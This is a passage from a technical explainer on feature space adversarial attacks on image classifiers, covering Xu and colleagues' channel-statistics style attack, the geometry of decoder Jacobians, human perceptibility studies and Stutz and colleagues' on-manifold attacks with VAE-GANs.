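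The longer network also gives a second converse. If the attacker adds a vector η from an ℓp ball to the embedding f(x), the attack is an ordinary ℓp attack on the classifier M(f⁻¹(·)), with f(x) as the clean input. PGD works on this classifier without changes, at least when the decoder has useful gradients.

### What the definition rules out

With an identity encoder and decoder, the definition rules out nothing at all. Suppose someone writes down, for every image x, any non-empty set S(x) of images that the attacker may substitute for it. Let A contain every function that sends each image to some member of its own set:

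$$A=\{\,a \;:\; a(x)\in S(x)\ \text{for every image } x\,\}$$

For any x and any x′ in S(x), one of these perturbation functions sends x to x′ and treats the other images in some permitted way. From x, the attack can therefore reach every image in S(x) and no others. The decoder condition holds with no error for any A because the encoder and decoder leave their inputs unchanged. The encoder condition holds if the classification task has at least one good classifier.

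This construction does not require x′ to resemble x. Pixel noise, rotations, stickers and repainting all qualify as feature space attacks, and so does replacing every picture with the same truck, as in the earlier example. Meeting the definition is therefore no evidence that an attack is subtle or worth defending against.

A nontrivial encoder and decoder restrict the attack in two ways. The attack depends on an image only through its embedding, so images with the same embedding have the same S(x). Every image in S(x) must also be a possible output of the decoder, so a decoder that produces only natural-looking images can keep noise out of S(x) without an explicit rule against it. These restrictions come from the particular f and f⁻¹, which the definition leaves open, and any others must come from A. Few interesting claims hold for feature space attacks in general, because they would also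 have to hold for the truck substitution.

### The same ball in new coordinates

Even a simple encoder can change what an ℓp bound means. Let the encoder multiply the image by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the space of images without changing any ℓ2 distance. The decoder multiplies by the transpose Qᵀ, which undoes this. If the attacker adds η to the embedding, then

$$f^{-1}(f(x)+\eta)=Q^{\top}(Qx+\eta)=x+Q^{\top}\eta,\qquad \|Q^{\top}\eta\|_2=\|\eta\|_2$$

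An attacker who can change the embedding within an ℓ2 ball can therefore make exactly the same changes to the image as one who can change the pixels within an ℓ2 ball of the same radius.

The ℓ∞ ball does change. Take two pixels and rotate by 45°, so that the embedding is ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₂ − x₁)/√2), and let each embedding number move by at most ε. In terms of the pixel changes δ₁ and δ₂, this means

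$$|\delta_1+\delta_2|\le\sqrt2\,\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\delta_2-\delta_1|\le\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$$

The larger of the two left-hand sides is always |δ₁| + |δ₂|, so the condition is |δ₁| + |δ₂| ≤ √2·ε. The square of allowed perturbations in the embedding therefore corresponds to a diamond in pixel space, which is an ℓ1 ball of radius √2·ε. With ε equal to 8 brightness steps, one pixel can move by up to 11.3 steps if the other stays still, but the two can't both move by more than 5.7.

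With more pixels the distortion can be much larger. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses an ℓ∞ ball in Fourier coordinates, which describe a picture as a sum of waves. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 values. If the transform is scaled to preserve ℓ2 length, changing a single pixel by c moves every wave's coefficient by only c/32, while changing all the pixels by c moves one coefficient by 32c. With the usual radius of 8/255, the attacker can therefore turn a single pixel from black to white but can brighten the whole channel by only a quarter of a brightness step. In pixel coordinates, both changes are limited to 8 brightness steps. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), a thesis, also notes that changes to few pixels can involve a great many waves.

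Neither set of coordinates is correct for every classifier. Faghri and colleagues study linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, without adversarial training, on data that a linear rule can separate. Under certain conditions, an ordinary linear network becomes as robust as a linear classifier can be to changes with a bounded ℓ2 norm. A linear convolutional network, which slides the same weights across the input, instead becomes maximally robust to changes with bounded Fourier coefficients. These results are for linear models, and deep networks may behave differently, but they show that a classifier's architecture can make it more robust to changes within one shape of ball than another, regardless of what people can see.

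### When the decoder bends and stretches

A trained decoder is not a rotation. For small changes, though, one can replace it with a matrix, its Jacobian J. This matrix has a row for each pixel value and a column for each embedding number, and each entry gives the rate at which that pixel value changes with that embedding number. If b = f(x) is the embedding and η is a small change, then

$$f^{-1}(b+\eta)\;\approx\; f^{-1}(b)+J\eta$$

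Like any matrix, J has a singular value decomposition. It gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in embedding space and perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … in pixel space, such that J maps a step of length 1 along vᵢ to a step of length σᵢ along uᵢ. J therefore maps an ℓ2 ball of radius ε in embedding space to an ellipsoid in pixel space with half-axes of length εσ₁, εσ₂ and so on.

Suppose the embedding has two numbers and the image has three pixels. Let the columns of the decoder's Jacobian J be (2, 2, 1) and (0.1, −0.2, 0.2), which are perpendicular, with lengths 3 and 0.3. An embedding ball of radius 0.01 then becomes a flat ellipse in pixel space, with half-axes of 0.03 and 0.003. The attacker cannot move the image in the remaining direction, (2, −1, −2). The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, whose embeddings Shaar and colleagues attack, has 4,096 embedding numbers for 196,608 pixel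 values, so its ellipsoid has no thickness in about 98% of the pixel dimensions, whereas an ℓ2 ball in pixel space has the same thickness in all of them.

An embedding longer than the image has the opposite problem. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 embedding has 32,768 numbers and the image has 3,072, so J must send at least 29,696 embedding directions to zero. A small step in one of those directions leaves the image almost unchanged, so encoding it again returns nearly the original embedding, and nearly the whole perturbation becomes decoding error. An attacker free to perturb this embedding in any direction would waste most of the effort, which is one practical reason to keep A small.

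The squared length of the pixel change is ηᵀJᵀJη. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, use the matrix JᵀJ, called the pullback metric, to find out which training images an image generator memorises. As *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) notes, its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values σᵢ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which a small step changes the output most, and *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (2022) uses the equivalent direction to attack an encoder. Someone attacking a classifier is after a high loss, however, and not a large pixel change. To first order, the best step within the ball raises the loss by

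$$\varepsilon\,\|J^{\top}\nabla_x L_M\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(u_i\cdot\nabla_x L_M)^2}$$

with the gradient taken at the decoded picture. A pixel direction helps the attacker only if the classifier is sensitive to it and the decoder stretches it.

The singular values also depend on the image. Rao and colleagues estimated how much the decoder expands small regions around different embeddings. The expansion was almost uniform for photographs of celebrity faces but varied more for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the largest singular values appeared to correspond to fine detail. The same embedding radius ε can therefore allow a large pixel change in one image and a small one in another. The larger change is not necessarily easier to see, because JᵀJ measures plain pixel distance. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) discusses replacing this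 with a distance between network features, but warns that features from an ordinary classifier inherit its vulnerability to adversarial examples.

The ellipsoid is only an approximation for small steps. A bound for steps of any size needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that the decoded images of two embeddings are never more than L times as far apart as the embeddings. For every η with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε,

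$$\|f^{-1}(b+\eta)-x\|_2\;\le\;\|f^{-1}(b)-x\|_2+L\,\varepsilon$$

The first term on the right is the reconstruction error, which appears because the ellipsoid is centred on the decoded copy, not on x. L is at least the largest singular value anywhere. In the three-pixel example, L = 3 gives the correct length for the long axis but overstates the short one tenfold.

In principle, this bound lets a pixel guarantee cover a feature space attack. If the classifier gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of r from the original, and the bound's right-hand side is at most r, the attack must fail. In practice, the reconstruction error alone can be as large as r, since Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 decoder moves images by 1.85 on average even when nothing is perturbed.

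### Choosing a space to search

An attacker may also use an embedding without wanting to leave the pixel ball. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, study attackers who see only the classifier's output scores and can't compute gradients. Such an attacker has to try changes and watch the scores, which is slow when a 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 values. So the attacker picks a smaller attack space Z and a map T that applies a member z of Z to the image, and solves

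$$\max_{z\in Z}\; L_M\big(T(z;x),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|T(z;x)-x\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

The direct pixel attack is the case where Z is the set of all possible pixel changes and T(z; x) = clip(x + z). The general form also fits Xu and colleagues' definition if the encoder and decoder are identity functions and each z has its own perturbation function. T can enforce the limit on pixel distance by including a projection onto the ball around x.

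There are two practical differences, though. T receives the original image, not just its embedding, so the attacks that Roith and colleagues test lose nothing in reconstruction. They also measure the budget in pixels, after applying T, whereas if an attacker bounds the embedding change, the resulting pixel change depends on the decoder. Their attack spaces restrict perturbations to part of the ℓp ball, while Xu and colleagues use theirs to produce perturbations outside it.

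The table shows how well the natural evolution strategy, a standard gradient-free method, works against one ImageNet classifier in four of these spaces. Any wrong label counts as a success.

| Attack space | Numbers to choose | Limit on the pixel change | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse picture, enlarged and added | 7,500 for a 50 × 50 grid | ℓ∞ | 98.4% |
| Low-frequency waves | 2,352 for 28 × 28 waves per colour | ℓ2 of 3 | 68.7% |
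| 50 squares of changeable size and place | 150 | ℓ∞ | 70.4% |
| One pixel's colour and place | 5 | one pixel | 2.5% |

The perturbation limits differ between the spaces, so only the coarse picture and the squares can be compared fairly. The squares need far fewer numbers but do worse, so a smaller space is not always better. The wave space uses the discrete cosine transform, which is an orthogonal change of coordinates, so an ℓ2 limit on its coefficients is the same limit on the pixels. Unlike the full rotation above, it keeps only the lowest frequencies, so the attacker searches a lower-dimensional slice of the ℓ2 ball.

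The way a set is described can affect an attack's success even when the set stays the same. Equal sets have equal maxima, as in the special-case proof, but an attacker with a limited number of queries may not find the maximum. Roith and colleagues ran one optimiser on CIFAR-10 with two descriptions of the same ℓ∞ ball. The first left the search unconstrained and projected each candidate onto the ball, which creates flat regions where many candidates give the same loss. The second wrote every candidate as x + ε·tanh(w), which stays inside the ball for any w. The projected version averaged 984 queries in its successful runs and failed on 0.5% of images, while the tanh version averaged 840 and never failed.

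## How does an attack on image style work, step by step?

The perturbation function must not change the part of the embedding that carries the label, but the definition does not identify that part. Xu and colleagues choose it using an idea from style transfer, a technique that redraws a photograph in the style of another picture. They treat two numbers per channel as style, which the attacker may change, and everything else as content.

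### Style and content in one channel

For ImageNet, the encoder is VGG-19 up to layer relu4_1. It turns a 224 × 224 photograph into 512 channels, each a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, B, that shows how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each grid count as style, which makes 1,024 style numbers per photograph. The normalised grid, (B − μ)/σ, counts as content.

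This division comes from Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. They give the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high mean in that channel, while the grid shows where the strokes are. To transfer the style of image q to image p, they keep p's normalised grid and give it q's mean and deviation:

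$$B^{o}=\sigma_q\,\frac{B^{p}-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}+\mu_q$$

Huang and Belongie's evidence that the mean and standard deviation of each channel capture style is indirect. Style-transfer networks learn faster if they reset these two numbers for each image separately rather than for a whole batch. This advantage remained when Huang and Belongie gave all the training images the same contrast, but it was much smaller when they first converted the images to a single style. Resetting the two numbers therefore seems to remove style, not just contrast.

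The division is imperfect, though. When Xu and colleagues changed only the means, mostly the background and overall colour tone changed. Changing only the deviations affected relative colour and the object's shape, which is often what identifies it.

### Two sets of allowed changes

In the feature augmentation attack, which Xu and colleagues use by default, the attacker scales the mean and the deviation of each channel c by separate factors:

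$$a(B)_{h,w,c}=e^{\tau^{\sigma}_c}\,(B_{h,w,c}-\mu_c)+e^{\tau^{\mu}_c}\,\mu_c,\qquad |\tau^{\sigma}_c|\le\varepsilon,\quad |\tau^{\mu}_c|\le\varepsilon$$

Here h and w give the position in the grid. For untargeted attacks, ε is ln 1.5, so each factor lies between 2/3 and 1.5. For attacks towards a chosen label, ε is ln 2, so each factor lies between 1/2 and 2. Because the limit applies to the logarithm of each factor, the attacker can divide by as much as they can multiply.

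For example, an attacker could take a channel with four values, [1, 2, 3, 6], and raise its standard deviation by 1.5 and lower its mean to 2/3.

1. The mean is 3, so the differences from it are [−2, −1, 0, 3]. The standard deviation is √3.5, or about 1.87.
2. Multiplying the differences by 1.5 gives [−3, −1.5, 0, 4.5].
3. The new mean is 3 × 2/3 = 2. Adding it gives [−1, 0.5, 2, 6.5].

The new deviation is 2.81, and the normalised values are unchanged at about [−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60].

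The decoder cannot produce an image whose embedding contains the −1, because a relu layer replaces every negative number with zero. Wherever the original grid has a zero, the formula gives (mean factor − deviation factor) × μ. This is negative whenever the attacker raises the deviation by more than the mean, and then no decoder can bring the decoding error to zero.

Scaling also usefully prevents the attacker from requesting a pattern that the encoder did not find in the photograph, because a channel that is zero everywhere stays zero.

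In the feature interpolation attack, the attacker instead supplies k example images and mixes their styles. The new list of means can be any average of the examples' means, using nonnegative weights that add up to one, and likewise for the deviations. Suppose two examples have means of 2 and 6 and deviations of 1 and 3 in the channel above. Equal weights give a mean of 4 and a deviation of 2, so [1, 2, 3, 6] becomes about [1.9, 2.9, 4, 7.2]. Unlike scaling, mixing can raise a channel that was zero throughout.

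With 512 channels and a handful of examples, the mixtures usually don't include the photograph's own style, in which case A does not contain the identity function. An unfinished version in the code that Xu released, *Feature Space Attack* (2020), avoids this by mixing the original image with 50 others of its class. It also uses the same weights for means and deviations, so only 50 numbers can be chosen freely, compared with 1,024 for scaling. Xu and colleagues still found that the two attacks perform similarly.

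Researchers still perturb channel statistics this way, now often to train models. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) perturbs them separately for each object in an image to prepare a segmentation model for changes in lighting and material. Its formula scales each mean within a limit and then adds a small shift, so it can also move a mean that is zero. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) applies the idea to microscope images of cells and warns that poorly controlled style perturbations can make a model's embeddings collapse.

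### Training the decoder

Xu and colleagues keep the encoder fixed and train the decoder on the training images of the classifier they want to attack. Each training step works as follows.

1. Take two images of the same class, x_p and x_q, and encode both.
2. Combine the normalised channels of x_p with the means and deviations of x_q, using Huang and Belongie's formula. This gives the embedding B°.
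3. Decode B° into a new image, x_r.
4. Compute the content loss, ‖f(x_r) − B°‖₂. This is the decoding error from the wellness condition, with a style swap as the perturbation.
5. Compute the style loss, which compares the channel means and deviations of x_r with those of x_q in several layers of the encoder. Xu and colleagues use four layers for ImageNet and two for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.
6. Adjust the decoder to reduce the sum of the two losses.

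The decoder is roughly the encoder in reverse, with a layer that enlarges the grid in place of each pooling layer that shrinks it. In the released code, training runs for 300,000 steps, which takes about two days for ImageNet.

Huang and Belongie trained a very similar decoder on about 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings. That decoder learns to turn photographs into paintings, a change too obvious for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Pairing images within a class instead trains the decoder on differences that occur between real photographs. Xu and colleagues also assume that two images of one class have the same content and differ only in style. This is a crude assumption, because two photographs of spaniels can differ in pose, background and the number of dogs.

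The attack also makes style changes that the training did not cover. Between two real photographs, the 1,024 style numbers tend to change together, because a darker scene or a blurrier lens affects many channels at once. The attacker may raise one channel and lower the next in combinations not found between any two photographs. Xu and colleagues therefore keep the penalty on decoding error during the attack.

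Neither loss compares pixels. Xu and colleagues rely on the encoder being shallow enough that images with similar embeddings also look similar. The training pairs in *Feature Space Attack* consist of two different images, so the decoder is also not trained to restore an unchanged embedding. Such a decoder is unlikely to reproduce the original pixels closely.

### Searching for the worst style

With the decoder fixed, the attack on one image runs as follows.

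1. The attacker encodes the image once, records the mean and deviation of every channel, and sets all the factors to 1.
2. The attacker builds the perturbed embedding and decodes it.
3. The decoded image goes to the classifier M, which gives the loss, and back through the encoder, which gives the decoding error.
4. The attacker computes how the combined objective changes with each factor and adjusts the factors.
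5. Any factor outside its range goes back to the nearest limit.

The released code repeats everything from the second step onwards 500 times for ImageNet and 2,000 times for CIFAR-10. Its loss compares the score of the correct label with the scores of wrong labels, and stops improving once the wrong labels lead by 1. After that, the search can improve the objective only by reducing the decoding error.

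To adjust the factors, Xu and colleagues first limit every entry of the gradient to 10/√n, where n is the number of variables. The limit is about 0.44 for a list of 512 means. They then use Adam, a standard optimiser that sets each variable's step size from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. PGD's sign step tended to cause a large decoding error, and writing the factors with a tanh function, as some pixel-space attacks do to stay within an ℓ∞ ball, was numerically unstable.

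They do not explain the trouble with sign steps, but a likely reason is that a sign step moves all 1,024 factors by the same amount, including those that barely affect the loss. These useless changes probably add up and move the embedding to places where the decoder works badly. Adam's first step is also nearly a sign step, but after that it hardly moves a factor whose gradient keeps changing sign.

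Sign steps can still achieve a high success rate, however. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, used them to solve the same scaling problem and kept the penalty on decoding error. They added momentum, which averages the gradient over earlier steps, and randomly resized the image before each classification. Their version fooled the models it was computed on for 95.5% of images, compared with 54.2% for the original method. It also stopped at a different scale for each image and allowed scaling factors up to 3.5 instead of 3, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser. The objection to sign steps concerned decoding error, which the paper does not report.

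The two groups also report different results for transfer attacks. Xu and colleagues report success rates of 48% to 68% on four networks that were not used to craft the attack, compared with 30% to 62% for PGD. When Liu and colleagues tried the original style attack on a different target, it succeeded on 12.4% of images, while their own version reached 58.3%. How well style changes transfer seems to depend heavily on the models and the search.

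### Can people tell?

In Xu and colleagues' first human study, 110 users each saw 50 pairs of images, an original and its attacked version, for 3 seconds per pair and picked the realistic one. They picked the attacked image 41.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attack is "largely imperceptible".

The 41.9% is an average over eleven attack strengths, from no perturbation to factors up to 1.5. The table gives seven of them, with the accuracy of the attacked ResNet-50 at the same strength.

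| Largest factor allowed | Choices for the attacked image | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (decoded, not perturbed) | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| 1.1 | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| 1.15 | 49.0% | 42.2% |
| 1.2 | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| 1.3 | 43.2% | 9.4% |
| 1.4 | 39.2% | 6.3% |
| 1.5 | 35.8% | 4.7% |

Ten users judged each of the 50 pairs at each strength, which makes 500 choices per row. If everyone guessed, the share would typically differ from 50% by about 2 percentage points. The first three rows are consistent with guessing, whereas 35.8% is far too low. (The choices are not fully independent, because the same people and images recur, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.)

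To interpret these numbers, suppose that users who notice the alteration pick the original and the rest guess. If the share who notice is d, the attacked image gets (1 − d)/2 of the choices. Then 41.9% means that users noticed the alteration about 16% of the time, and 35.8% means about 28%. That is a lot for a 3-second glance, and Xu and colleagues use the 1.5 setting for untargeted attacks. The results at 1.15 are better evidence for the attack, because the classifier is right less than half the time and users could hardly tell the images apart.

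Xu and colleagues tried three encoder depths and found that shallow encoders mostly change colours, while deeper ones also change outlines and textures. According to the notes in *Feature Space Attack*, the deeper versions are more harmful but look less natural. The same notes report that this study used the shallowest decoder, while the tests on hardened ImageNet classifiers used the deepest. The 41.9% therefore applies to milder images than the ones that defeated those classifiers.

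Xu and colleagues also asked users to compare images from the style attack with images from five other attacks. The PGD comparison used a hardened ImageNet classifier, and the others used an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Other attack | Users who preferred it | Users who preferred the style attack | Its success rate | Success rate of the style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 60% | 40% | 58% | 88% |
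| Semantic (recolours with a colouring network) | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| HSV (shifts hue and saturation everywhere) | 20% | 79% | 64% | 100% |
| Manifold (perturbs a generative model's embedding) | 27% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Art (imposes the style of an artwork) | 11% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues call the style attack's image quality comparable to PGD's, but users preferred PGD's images by three to two. The style attack fooled the classifier more often, though its images were somewhat less natural.

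The wins over the other four are less informative than they look. The manifold attack had no published settings for ImageNet, so Xu and colleagues built a version with their own network structure, which may not suit it. The HSV and semantic attacks are also easy to spot, so looking better than they do does not make an image imperceptible. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), people rated single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Real photographs averaged about 0.92, images from the HSV attack −1.06, and images from the semantic attack −1.67. The attacks in that study had to fool a hardened classifier, which probably made the changes more visible, and the study did not include the style attack.

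Fazlija and colleagues also criticise the forced choice between two answers because it does not record how sure people are. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, which affects even the three encouraging rows above. To show that any difference is negligible, a study has to fix in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, and then test whether the real one is smaller.

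### How far the pixels move

Besides the human study, Xu and colleagues report pixel distances, which are much larger for the style attack than for PGD. They see this as a sign that style changes are substantial but natural. But part of the distance comes from the decoder. The table gives average ℓ2 distances from the original image for hardened classifiers, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Classifier | PGD | Decoded, not perturbed | Style attack |
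|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.04 | 1.05 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' training | 1.51 | 1.85 | 4.08 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 9.24 | 44.67 | 54.89 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 19.48 | 44.98 | 69.07 |

On ImageNet, an untargeted style attack moves an image about six times as far from the original in ℓ2 distance as PGD does, but encoding and decoding the image without any perturbation already moves it almost five times as far. The ℓ2 distance is 44.67 for the unperturbed copies and 54.89 for the attacked images. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, these distances are about 29 and 36 brightness steps per color value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ∞ distance shows no effect of the perturbation, since the largest change to a single value averages 0.88 for the unperturbed copies and 0.86 for the attacked images.

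It is tempting to subtract 44.67 from 54.89 and credit the style change with the remaining 10.22. This would be wrong, because the two changes have directions as well as lengths. Write r for the change from the original to the unperturbed copy and s for the change from that copy to the attacked image. Then

$$\|r+s\|_2^2=\|r\|_2^2+\|s\|_2^2+2\,r\cdot s$$

Suppose the reconstruction error r has length 4 and the style change s has length 3. If they are perpendicular, their sum has length 5, and subtracting 4 from 5 gives 1, which underestimates the style change. If s points directly against r, their sum has length 1, so the perturbed image is closer to the original than the reconstruction without the style change.

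The table therefore only limits the length of s. It is at least the difference between the last two columns and at most their sum:

| Classifier | Smallest possible average of ‖s‖₂ | Largest possible | If r and s are perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.96 | 3.06 | about 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' training | 2.23 | 5.93 | about 3.6 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 10.2 | 99.6 | about 32 |
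| ImageNet, chosen label | 24.1 | 114 | about 52 |

The last column is only a rough guide because it treats the averages as if they belonged to one typical image. The directions r and s may not be close to perpendicular, as two random directions in a space with 150,528 dimensions would be, because they come from the same decoder and probably both concentrate on edges and texture. If they were perpendicular, reconstruction would account for about two thirds of the squared distance in the untargeted ImageNet attack and about a fifth on CIFAR-10. So the decoder may well be responsible for much of the large distance on ImageNet, while most of the distance on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the style change.

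Xu and colleagues do not report the distance between the attacked image and the unperturbed copy, which would show how large the style change is. Even the smallest possible values of that distance are larger than PGD's distances in three of the four rows, so the style change is probably large in its own right. It is also what fools the classifier, since accuracy on the unperturbed copies is about as high as on the originals.

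The example pictures Xu and colleagues print are closer to their originals than is typical in these tests. Four attacked photographs, of a spaniel, an espresso, a balloon and a llama, lie at ℓ2 distances of 20.75 to 28.55 from their originals. The average distance for the ImageNet decoder is well above this even when nothing is perturbed, so these examples probably come from a shallower decoder.

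Xu and colleagues also compare the two attacks by distance in the embedding, using the rescaled distances that were used earlier to estimate the decoding error. The style attack's distance is close to PGD's on the CIFAR-10 classifier (43.38 against 41.71) and smaller in the targeted ImageNet attack (283 against 375). These distances exclude the changes that the style attack makes on purpose but include any change that PGD makes to the normalised grid, so they can't establish that the style attack changes the embedding only slightly.

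## What changes when the encoder and decoder are a generative model?

A generative model already has a decoder that produces images, so an attacker does not have to train one as Xu and colleagues did. The model's embedding, often called a latent code, can be short enough for an attacker to change every number in it. The attacker then does not need a rule that separates style from content, but without that rule the attack can also change the content.

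Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, attacked latent codes two years before the general definition appeared. They wanted to test the claim that a classifier cannot be both accurate on ordinary images and robust to attacks. Their answer depends on where adversarial examples lie relative to real images.

### The data manifold

A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 numbers, and almost any choice of those numbers looks like television static. Researchers often assume that real images lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. For example, if we shift, slant, enlarge and rotate the letter A in one font, six numbers describe the result: two for the shift, two for the slant, one for the size and one for the angle. These images form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. Moving along the surface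 gives another clean A, while moving off it may give an A with speckles.

Nobody knows the manifold of real photographs, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset with a known one. FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, slants, sizes and angles. The program that draws the letters is the true decoder, and an attacker can compute gradients through it. For handwritten characters, small pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold with VAE-GANs. A VAE-GAN is a variational autoencoder with an extra network trained to distinguish the decoder's images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic output.

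They trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. If f_y and f_y⁻¹ are the encoder and decoder for class y, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le 0.3} L_M\big(f_y^{-1}(f_y(x)+\zeta),\,y\big)$$

where ζ is the change to the latent code. In the learned models the code has ten numbers, which the attack also keeps between −2 and 2. Training makes these codes roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so two random codes are typically about 4.5 apart. The largest allowed change has length 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, which is roughly a fifth of that distance.

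Stutz and colleagues count the result as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its correct label is still y. With p for the true distribution of images and labels, the new image x̃ must satisfy

$$M(\tilde x)\ne y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every other label } y'$$

Stutz and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with a task in which every input in one class is the number 0 and every input in the other is the number ε. An attacker who changes 0 to ε makes any good classifier change its answer, but the new answer is correct, so this is not an adversarial example. Some arguments for a conflict between accuracy and robustness allow the attacker to make such changes, so Stutz and colleagues doubt that these arguments apply to real data.

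Since p is unknown for real images, the class-specific decoders have to stand in for it. A decoder trained only on fives should produce only fives. The ten numbers need not contain the label, because the choice of decoder supplies it, so on their own they may fail the encoder condition of the three-part definition. We can fix this by adding the label to the embedding and letting A change only the ten numbers. The attacker then knows exactly which part of the embedding carries the label and does not change it, at least if each decoder stays within its class.

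A single VAE-GAN for all classes lacks this protection. Stutz and colleagues reduced the limit on ζ from 0.3 to 0.1, but some attacked images still crossed into another class.

### Why ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also ran an ordinary pixel-space attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. For each adversarial image in FONTS, they searched the manifold for the nearest image with the same font and letter, which was almost always the original. The adversarial image was therefore about as far from the manifold as from the original, so the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. For handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold near each image by a flat space through 50 similar images and found the same.

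Random noise would also be nearly at a right angle to the surface, so the attack's right angle is not very surprising. On average, a random direction in 784 dimensions has only 6/784 of its squared length along a six-dimensional surface. Its distance from the surface would be about 99.6% of its total length, and the angle would be about 85°. The measurement does show that the attack is not concentrated in the few directions that shift or turn the letter.

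Stutz and colleagues explain this by assuming that a well-trained classifier has nearly the same low loss everywhere on the manifold near x. Moving along the manifold then hardly changes the loss, so the gradient points almost straight off it, and PGD leaves the manifold by following the gradient. The loss can't be exactly constant on the manifold around x, because the attack on latent codes does find on-manifold adversarial examples there, although with much more difficulty than the pixel attack.

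The on-manifold examples also look different, because the perturbation might remove the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas the pixel attack adds noise. These changes are usually larger than the noise when measured in pixel space.

### On-manifold errors and test error

An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified image that could have occurred in the test set. Stutz and colleagues therefore argue that robustness on the manifold is essentially the same as generalisation, the ability to classify new images correctly. To test this, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. The on-manifold attack succeeded less often as the test error fell. The relationship was clear for FONTS and handwritten characters and looser for clothing, where the VAE-GANs were less accurate.

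This is good evidence that the two quantities are closely connected, but they measure different things. Test error is the share of random images that the classifier gets wrong, whereas the attacker needs only one misclassified image within reach of each original. Suppose two classifiers have the same test error because each gets 1% of the manifold wrong. If the first classifier's errors are all in one region, the attack succeeds only on images near that region, but if the second's are scattered in tiny patches, nearly every image may have one within reach.

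The connection suggests a way to improve accuracy, which is to train on the images that the on-manifold attack finds:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L_M\big(f_y^{-1}(f_y(x)+\zeta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here η is the limit on the latent change. On FONTS, this on-manifold adversarial training reduced the test error considerably, especially with few training images, and the learned decoder worked nearly as well as the true one. The benefit was smaller but still significant for handwritten characters and mostly disappeared for clothing and faces. When Stutz and colleagues used adversarial shifts, slants and rotations of the real images instead of a learned decoder, the benefit returned for both characters and clothing, so the learned decoder probably caused the poor results. With one VAE-GAN for all classes, the training slightly reduced accuracy because some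 training images no longer matched their labels.

Neither on-manifold training nor more training data protected the classifier against ordinary pixel attacks. More data did not make it more vulnerable either, so accuracy and pixel robustness did not conflict in these experiments. Ordinary adversarial training reduced accuracy, but about 1.5 to 2 times as much training data could restore it. The datasets were small and simple, and the same relationship between accuracy and robustness may not hold for large photographs.

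### Content and style in one code

Xu and colleagues object that this attack does not separate an object's main features from secondary ones such as style. One number in a latent code may affect colour, outline and pose together, so a perturbation can damage the content and make the picture look worse. Participants in their human study preferred the style attack, which is consistent with this objection.

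The objection is correct about latent codes, and the attack with a single VAE-GAN shows that mixing can change even the label. The human study is weaker support because users may have disliked either the perturbed content or the output of the decoder that Xu and colleagues built for ImageNet. Stutz and colleagues report that most of their attacked faces look unrealistic because the VAE-GANs approximate the manifold badly. Showing users unperturbed copies from both decoders would help separate the two explanations.

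Čermák and Adam control how much of the content changes by choosing where in the decoder to intervene. They split the decoder into an early part D₁ and a late part D₂ and add the perturbation p between them:

$$\tilde x = D_2\big(D_1(z)+p\big)$$

where z is the latent code. In terms of the general definition, the embedding is the output of D₁ and the decoder f⁻¹ is D₂. If D₁ does nothing, this is an attack on the latent code. If D₂ does nothing, it is a pixel attack.

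For ImageNet they used BigBiGAN, a generative model with an encoder, and made a classifier label pictures of animals as broccoli. The attack runs in the opposite direction to PGD:

1. It starts from a picture that the classifier already labels "broccoli".
2. It changes p so that the picture moves closer to the animal.
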